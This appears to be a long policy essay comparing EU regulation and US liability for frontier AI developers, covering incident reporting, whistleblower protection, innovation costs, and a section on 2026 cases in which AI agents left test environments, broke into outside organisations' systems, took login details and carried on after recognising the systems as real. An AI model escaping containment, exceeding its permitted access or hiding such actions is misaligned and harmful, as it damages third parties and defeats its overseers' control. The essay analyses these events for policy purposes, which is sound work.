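American states get much less information. California's law requires large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's and Illinois's laws require the same from 2027. None of the three laws gives officials the power to test a model.

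Companies still fear disclosure under regulation, because an honest answer to the AI Office can lead to a fine or a recall. Officials also depend heavily on what companies choose to examine. An American developer that makes only a shallow assessment will have little to put in its summary. The AI Office could run a missing test itself, but only if somebody there realised it was missing.

### Incident reports

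All four jurisdictions in the table require developers to report certain incidents. The rules in the New York State Legislature's and Illinois General Assembly's texts are not yet in force. The European deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice, not the Act itself.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
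| Usual deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
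| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Public? | No, confidentiality rules apply | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2028 | No, but anonymised annual summaries from 2029 |

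The American definitions leave out many warning signs. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or killed. The European Code would give the developer five days to report it. In the American laws, only the deception clause clearly applies before any harm occurs, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception.

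The American deadlines also depend on what a company notices, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. California already accepts reports from members of the public, and New York and Illinois will too, but outsiders will rarely know what happened inside a company.

Exempting the reports from public-records requests, as New York and Illinois do, should make companies a little more willing to write them. But the exemptions do not stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's copy in discovery, so a company's lawyers may treat every report as a possible trial exhibit.

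Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published the number of incident reports it received in 2026. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers are reporting few incidents because few have happened or because the definition is narrow.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has decided not to test or report. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. An engineer on a product team who saw the same evidence would not have this protection, although general employment laws might help.

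California's law lets employees sue over retaliation and ask a judge for an immediate order against the company, according to National Law Review. Illinois's law creates no such right to sue, and its main penalty clause doesn't mention retaliation, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. Illinois does require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

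New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which leaves employees with the state's general labour law.

In the EU, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees, and an employer who dismisses a whistleblower must prove there was another reason. But it protects reports about breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a danger that violates no rule may be less protected than in California. And many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, where European employment protection would be hard to enforce.

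The directive protects reports to the press only in limited circumstances, for example when the public is in imminent danger. The AI laws in California and Illinois protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

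## The 2026 agent escapes under both regimes

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The events resemble the hypothetical worm described by van der Merwe and colleagues. The damage was limited, but courts and regulators have had several months to respond to a real case.

### The incidents

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on the test environment to keep them off the internet.

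The agents got onto the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, apparently in search of answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19. It told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI models were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

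Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It carried on even after it had identified the system as real in its written reasoning.

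Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the review began, and published its findings on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed a break-in. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, those two might still not know that they had grounds to sue.

### The evidence of carelessness

OpenAI's technical report would be useful to a plaintiff in a negligence case. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the internet against the rules of the test. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI found that an internal service had been taken over and shut it down. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

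OpenAI also identifies a precaution that might have worked. It already monitored the reasoning of some models, but mainly when staff used them for coding. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That comes close to conceding that a feasible precaution existed and that it would have prevented the harm, both of which a plaintiff has to prove. But another alarm might not have prevented the harm, since staff received one in June and let the test continue. American courts also generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of carelessness before it.

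Claims over the Anthropic incidents might be easier to win, although the models used only basic techniques. Anthropic accepts that checking for internet connections before the tests and watching the logs during them could have prevented the break-ins. Such a check costs very little compared with the possible harm, as a radio would have for the tugboat. Anthropic says it is making its fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this is not a legal admission, and it could still argue in court that Irregular should share the blame.

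Damages would be hard to recover in both cases. A hacked company mostly spends money on investigators and on replacing passwords, and a court may treat these costs as purely financial losses, which are rarely recoverable in negligence. Under strict liability the plaintiff would not have to prove a lack of care, but would probably still have to show that the law compensates this kind of loss.

### What Hugging Face asked for

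Hugging Face was the best placed to sue, but it did not. Instead, it asked OpenAI for computing power and records. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI has contributed to Hugging Face's account of the break-in and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defence.

Not suing makes commercial sense for Hugging Face. It is a business partner of OpenAI, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, and a lawsuit could take years to recover a modest sum. The possibility of a suit may also have given Hugging Face some bargaining power, in which case liability had an effect without anyone going to court.

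A private arrangement is worse for everybody else because it produces no ruling on what careful containment requires and no sworn testimony about why staff let the test continue in June. The break-in is also close to the kind of near miss that Weil proposes to punish, but a court cannot award punitive damages if no victim brings a claim.

### The LASST and Florida actions

The suit that did follow came from a bystander, the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction and no damages. According to CNBC, this is apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

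LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute and therefore also the state's Unfair Competition Law. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI could well contest its right to sue, since the hacked computers belonged to Hugging Face.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST's complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers knew this or were wilfully blind to it. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended.

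LASST also cites California's rule that a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove its own case, however, and a court might not treat an agent's knowledge as the company's. The June 27 alarm may be LASST's best evidence, because some employees knew by then that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, though they did not know that the agents would attack an outsider.

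The word "knowingly" also weakens the order that LASST wants, which would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. The law already forbids this, but an injunction would let a judge punish OpenAI for disobeying it without a new lawsuit. However, it might not cover another accident, and it would not specify what isolation or monitoring OpenAI should use. LASST also asks the court to prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices more generally, which could cover careless testing if the judge were willing to spell out what careful testing involves.

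An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

On September 28, the day before LASST filed, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. His request is much broader than LASST's. The AI Office can restrict a model on the European market, but it has no express power to halt a company's research. A Florida judge would have to decide whether to order such a halt based on the evidence the two sides chose to present. At the end of September, both requests were pending.

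Some members of Congress preferred a rule that applies before harm occurs. The Next Web reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosures. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. That ability might have shortened the July break-in, but only if somebody had decided to use it.

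### The Commission's inquiry

European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both contacted the Commission before making the incidents public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission could not yet have compelled them to cooperate, because its enforcement powers began on August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

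News reports disagree about when formal questions followed, and give dates in August, October and November. The best account comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who spoke to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on November 9. Diário de Notícias and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) both took part. She described two rounds:

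- In August the Commission sent general requests to the leading AI companies.
- On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents.

The first round fits the August 29 date that Mondaq gives for the earliest requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on September 1 but did not name the recipients. On October 9, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, which probably explains why some later articles date the requests to October. Bloomberg's anonymous sources also say that in October the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents. There may have been informal contact then, but Virkkunen's own date is better evidence for when the formal questions were sent. The replies arrived on November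 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

In November the Commission asked basic questions: how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed. Both companies had already filed incident reports. One of OpenAI's concerned a German website that its agents had hijacked in the spring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. But Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. The regulator therefore learned about individual cases through the reporting duty, but not how large the problem was.

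The Commission has not opened formal proceedings, although some coverage suggests otherwise. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. That was still the position on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

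### Whether the AI Act covers these tests

If proceedings open, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission seems to have two possible answers. One is that a model comes under the Act when it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official quoted by Punto Informatico gave Hugging Face as an example of this. The other, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek traces that view to Article 55's duty to assess risks from development.

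These answers lead to different duties. Suppose two companies test equally dangerous models with equally poor containment, and only one model escapes. On the official's reading, only the company whose model escaped could be in breach of the Act. On the other reading, both companies have broken the Act by assessing the risk badly, and the Commission could act against the company whose model stayed contained without waiting for an escape. This reading would protect people better, but it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing.

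The argument for the exemption is strongest for OpenAI's prototype and the internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents, because neither was for sale. It is much weaker for any model that customers could already buy when the company tested it. OpenAI says the prototype drove most of the activity at Hugging Face, so OpenAI has a better argument than if GPT-5.6 Sol had acted alone.

The incidents the companies disclosed in July all happened after the Act's duties began to apply but before the Commission could enforce them, so the companies may also argue that it cannot fine them for that period. The Commission could partly avoid this dispute by focusing on what the companies have done since August 2, such as how completely they reported and whether they revised their risk assessments.

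### How the two responses compare

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with officials | California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Politico | Both companies briefed the Commission before publishing in July |
| Compulsory questions about the incidents | California's subpoena to OpenAI, end of September | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, November 6 |
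| Compensation | LASST seeks none, and Hugging Face asked for help in kind | None, since fines do not go to victims |
| Binding change in conduct | Two requests for injunctions, undecided at the end of September | None by December 6 |

Europe was in contact with the companies first, but this depended on their cooperation because its powers were not yet in force. California's Attorney General then subpoenaed OpenAI about the incidents more than five weeks before the Commission sent its own compulsory questions. This was hardly a success for private liability, since a private plaintiff such as LASST would normally have to get past a motion to dismiss before it could demand OpenAI's files.

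The Commission's requests carry a larger threat because, according to Mondaq, the AI Act's heavy fines also apply to incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission might struggle to follow up with its own tests, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the prototype. OpenAI could also argue that the power to test does not extend to a model it never sold. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 staff, according to The Next Web, and would have to examine two companies at once.

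In principle, the American regime offers more to victims seeking compensation. Hugging Face could still have brought its own claim, and the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered could also bring claims. So far, though, a victim's best way to get redress has been to ask the developer for help.

### What the companies changed themselves

Both companies altered their practices before any court or regulator ordered them to. OpenAI's changes, some of which were still under way when it published its report in August, include:

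- stricter controls on its research systems, at the cost of slower research
- two independent layers of network isolation around risky tests
- monitoring of models' reasoning during training and testing, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a problem
- an expectation that staff will pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false
- checks for dangerous behaviour in models that it uses only internally
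- clearer rules on who can stop a test.

Anthropic said it would monitor its test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more thoroughly. It also paused some training and reorganised, according to a summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

The rule on pausing is probably the most useful of these, because it addresses what went wrong on June 27. Staff who are unsure about an alert must now stop the test, whereas in June they could let it run. But OpenAI can abandon the rule at any time. If it wrote the rule into its safety framework, California could penalise a violation. The Commission could make the rule binding if OpenAI offered it as a commitment in formal proceedings.

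Outsiders can only partly see how well the changes match the failures. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excludes the warnings in May and the decision on June 27, which a plaintiff's lawyer or a regulator would want to ask about first. Anthropic has promised METR access to all its transcripts for a similar review.

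It is hard to tell what prompted the changes. OpenAI announced its first measures on July 21, before LASST had sued and before the Commission had enforcement powers, so no pending case can explain those measures. OpenAI may have expected the lawsuit and the Commission's new powers, and it also had customers and a reputation to protect.

### How far one episode can settle the comparison

The episode did not test liability's main weakness, because both companies could easily have paid for the damage. It did test whether victims can trace harm, with mixed results. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself but needed OpenAI to confirm its source, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases knew nothing until Anthropic told them. The record would be very different if the developers had stayed silent, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agent misbehaviour.

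The European record is also unrepresentative, because the Commission was using its powers for the first time and the main events happened before those powers took effect. A second case would probably go faster, especially if the Commission had decided by then how the research exemption works.

The limited damage probably slowed both litigation and regulation. Hugging Face had little to gain from suing, and the Commission had no emergency to justify opening its first case on disputed legal ground. After an attack that shut down hospitals, victims would sue within days and regulators would not wait until November to ask how many incidents there had been, though neither response would undo the attack. The time to prevent the break-in was the two weeks between the alarm on June 27 and the first intrusion at Hugging Face on July 11, when the decision to stop the tests rested with OpenAI's own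 staff.

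## What each regime costs in innovation

OpenAI would have lost some research time if it had stopped its tests on June 27. A law that made every developer stop more often would cause a greater loss, and people waiting for useful products would bear part of it.

Safety law can hold back innovation in several ways. Companies spend money on compliance, including tests, reports and lawyers. They delay or withhold some releases, and some useful activity never starts. Companies also hesitate because they cannot tell what the law requires.

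Central regulation hinders innovation mainly through compliance work and delay, because its duties apply before release, even to models that would never have hurt anyone. Liability requires less paperwork, but it can lead companies to drop useful activities that might get them sued. Both create legal uncertainty. Under negligence, a jury may decide years later what care was reasonable. Under a new regulator, companies have to guess how officials will interpret their powers.

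### The dispute over strict liability

Weil argues that strict liability, if courts apply it properly, discourages an activity only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. He adds that regulation sacrifices more innovation for the same gain in safety. Officials know less about frontier models than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules are also better at spreading known precautions than at producing new ones, whereas a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent them.

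An English court wrote in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit it creates, as in the earlier example of the model that finds software flaws. He thinks vaccines show the danger, because liability has probably driven some very useful ones off the market.

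General-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan expects much of the loss to come from small decisions about what a model will do, and less from decisions to abandon a model. In one of his examples, most people who ask about safe doses of a common medicine want to avoid an accident, but a few intend to harm themselves.

Suppose each answer is worth $1 to the public on average, the developer earns 10 cents of this, and the expected harm is 30 cents. Each answer then makes society 70 cents better off on average. Under strict liability, the developer loses 20 cents per answer, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, it keeps answering if it expects a court to find that reasonable.

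Weil would rather subsidise the benefits, through grants, tax credits or prizes, than excuse developers from liability for the harm. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision to refuse medical questions. A developer that receives $100 million a year for useful work gets the money whether or not its model answers them. A payment of 90 cents per answer would work, because the developer would then earn 70 cents, the same amount that society gains. But if the government paid 90 cents for a kind of answer that is worth 20 cents to the public and causes 30 cents of harm, the developer would profit from making society worse off. The government would therefore need a different rate for each kind of answer. Ramakrishnan doubts that it will create such a scheme soon, and does not think it obviously should.

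Weil has a better reply when a cheap safeguard exists. If checking for signs of distress costs 5 cents per answer and cuts the expected harm from 30 cents to 3, the developer earns 2 cents per answer under strict liability and keeps answering. Society gains 92 cents, compared with 70 without the check. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often developers can make a risky use safer at low cost, which nobody has measured.

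A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would leave the medicine question under negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, would. He sees no way to classify these cases without weighing their risks against their benefits, which negligence already requires.

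Negligence can also deter useful work, because courts make mistakes and even a company that wins has to pay its lawyers. Ramakrishnan concedes this and suggests that judges should dismiss more weak claims early. He also rejects Weil's view that negligence cannot cover the decision to release a model. If he is right, a jury that misjudges a good model's benefits could keep it off the market under negligence too.

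### What liability did in other industries

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that many innovative technologies had some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services. This is weak evidence that liability stops innovation, because legislators tend to protect industries they already want to encourage. Cars and most medical devices developed without such general protection.

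Statistical studies find that liability can either increase or reduce innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimate that at the average level of liability cost, liability raised the intensity of research and development by 15 percent, probably because firms looked for safer designs. At very high levels, it reduced that intensity. The study compares firms at one point in time, so it cannot fully rule out that innovative firms paid more for liability insurance because their products were riskier.

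The paper also measures liability by what firms spent on insurance. Frontier developers can insure against ordinary mistakes, and the positive effect on innovation may well carry over to that kind of liability. Their exposure to a catastrophe, which insurers will not cover, looks more like the very high liability costs that reduced innovation.

A sudden change in liability gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, the rich company that had supplied Vitek's material, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent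 relative to the others.

The evidence suggests that the decline was not caused by patients losing interest in implants. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which faced similar demand and could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, without subtracting the value of the injuries that fewer devices may have prevented. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

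Research on the materials themselves did not decline, even at DuPont, probably because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. A frontier developer could react similarly. If it earned $20 million a year from hospitals but faced a 1 percent annual chance of a $5 billion judgment over medical errors, its expected liability would be $50 million a year. It would stop serving hospitals and keep selling to everyone else. The start-ups that build medical tools on its model would lose far more than the developer would.

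Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, especially if the companies building the final products are small and would go bankrupt after an accident. The comparison is less useful for dangers that a model poses regardless of who buys it. For example, a developer cannot avoid liability for a model's hacking ability by dropping one group of customers.

Lawsuits against the makers did less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Large-scale litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time a defendant was around 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Other firms making such devices also slowed down, but less. Applications for other types did not fall, the firms' patenting did not slow, and the number of new devices of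 the disputed type recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

A seven-year slowdown would be very long for AI, since developers replace their models every few months. A device company can also switch to another type of product, whereas a frontier developer has only a few general models, so a dispute over one could affect most of its business. But a developer can usually modify a model much faster than an implant maker can redesign a heart valve, so it may reach the safer version sooner. Because there are so few frontier companies, the average response of 45 device makers is at best a rough guide to how they would respond.

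### What Europe's data protection law did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies use personal data and has applied since May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies and allows large fines, in its case up to 4 percent of annual revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent. Of 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

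The apps that disappeared had very few users, according to a later abstract of *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*. The new apps that were never released were a greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that GDPR will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, though they do not put a value on the added privacy. Nearly every app was subject to GDPR, so they had no good comparison group, and some of the decline may have had other causes.

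Investment fell too. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study of venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. European companies had 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than expected from the American trend, and the gap was wider for companies under three years old and those that relied heavily on data.

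This kind of comparison can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money from one region to the other. If each region had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. Europe would appear to have lost 18 percent of its deals, although it had lost 10 percent. The study found similar results when it compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a worry. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that American investors made fewer European deals and invested less after the law took effect. The think tank ITIF (2025) gives the fall in their investment as 13 percent.

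These results don't apply well to frontier developers. The GDPR imposed legal work on millions of small developers and cut many of them off from advertising income. An expense of €5,000 can end an app that earns €3,000 a year, but it makes no difference to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training models. The studies are a better guide to how Europe's broader AI rules might affect start-ups that build on frontier models.

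Uncertainty about compliance may matter for both groups. The INFORMS summary suggests that some investors held back because they could not tell what authorities in different countries would accept as compliance. Frontier developers should have less of this difficulty because they deal mainly with one regulator, the AI Office. But the dispute over models still in testing shows that a single regulator can also leave a company unsure what is required.

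### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is rather old. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed draft of the AI Act, which the group considered the strictest version then under discussion. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff, paid at San Francisco salaries, for at least three months to test each model. It also included the costs of outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system.

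| Computing power used in training | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, describes its figures as rough. They leave out work that the final Code of Practice requires, such as monitoring after release and better protection against theft. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 0.7 percent of the investment in the largest model. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage also judged the most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though he had other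 concerns about the draft.

Some estimates give much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. Both figures can be consistent with the table, because the percentage depends on the size of the project. A €400,000 expense is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but only 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

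Delay could easily cost a frontier developer more than the paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra €50 million a week, holding it back for two weeks costs up to €100 million, about 70 times the compliance bill for the largest model in the table. The company may recover some of those sales later, but it may not win back customers who have gone to a competitor. The Code does not require a company to wait for the AI Office's approval, so the length of any delay depends largely on whether the company can do the testing and paperwork while it is still finishing the model.

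Companies have kept some AI products out of Europe, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data. Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in Europe the same year and blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Both announcements came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They are good evidence that European rules can delay AI products, but they don't show how much the rules on systemic risk hinder innovation. Companies in a dispute with regulators also have a reason to blame regulation.

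### What differing state laws cost

The American version of the compliance argument is more about the number of laws than their strictness. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that companies will need more lawyers for every additional state law, even though their products are the same everywhere. It also predicts disputes over vague terms in state bills, such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk".

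Complying with a second or third state law has probably added only modest costs for frontier developers so far. The three state laws are similar enough that a developer could use one framework for all of them, though it would also have to pay for the Illinois audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and European rules and finds that they differ more in which developers they cover than in how they govern those developers.

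The largest figure in this debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025, it estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

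The $600 billion is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and a poor measure of what companies spend on compliance. It also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, while only three states now have laws aimed at frontier developers' catastrophic risks. Even an accurate total would not show how much those three states' laws contribute to it.

Independent figures are not much more reliable. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its alternative was to ask three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need.

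### How rules and liability can help innovation

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that the EU wanted its AI laws to encourage adoption by giving users confidence and companies legal certainty. They are sceptical, because a draft of the AI Act required some systems to use complete and error-free data, and they feared that this unrealistic demand would deter companies from investing at all. They would prefer to make liability the main form of regulation.

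EU officials say that companies following the Code of Practice will have more legal certainty and may have lower administrative costs, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Nobody has yet published a measurement of either effect.

Medicine provides better evidence. Galasso and Luo cite research finding that stricter quality requirements for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, encouraged adoption by reducing doubts about quality. They also cite their own finding that press coverage of radiation accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce radiation risk. AI companies could respond to public fear in a similar way, but a model's tendency to deceive is much harder to measure than a scanner's radiation.

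Liability can also make customers more willing to buy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview quoted by Hyperdimensional that the legal system may be the biggest limit on AI's spread, because businesses cannot deploy AI until a person takes legal responsibility for what it does. A hospital that cannot judge how often a model fails may refuse to use it if the hospital has to pay for the errors, but may accept it if the developer, which knows more about the failures, has to pay. Clear rules on who pays could therefore increase adoption even if they increased the developer's costs.

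### Small and open-source developers

Compliance costs grow much more slowly than the cost of a model, so they burden small companies most. In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs as a share of the model's cost are 19 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest. The laws on frontier models partly avoid this problem because their thresholds for computing power and revenue exempt most small companies from the heaviest duties.

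Negligence liability has no revenue threshold, so a small developer can owe damages too. Even if it took reasonable care, it may be unable to afford a defense and may therefore settle a weak claim that Google would fight.

The Code's transparency duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless the model poses systemic risk, according to the think tank interface. A company that publishes a frontier model for free in Europe therefore has the same safety duties as OpenAI, without the same income from the model to pay for them. This matters less to Meta, which has a large advertising business, than it would to a non-profit laboratory.

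Strict liability would be harder still on open releases. If the developer in the medicine example gave the model away, it would earn nothing per answer but could still owe 30 cents for the expected harm. Adding the check for distress would not reliably help, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the check. Ramakrishnan notes that open models may allow independent safety research and reduce the power of a few large companies, but almost all of those benefits go to people other than the developer. If courts could trace the harm, strict liability would probably end many open releases that do more good than harm, as well as some that are harmful on balance.

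## Designs that combine rules and liability

Shavell's model suggests that rules and liability usually work better together than apart, and legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to combine them. The designs differ most in what a company gains by following the rules. Private certification protects it from some lawsuits, while the other designs in the table leave it liable.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Developer's liability |
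|---|---|---|---|
| Private certification with a safe harbour | Competing private bodies with a government licence | The same bodies | Reduced for companies that join |
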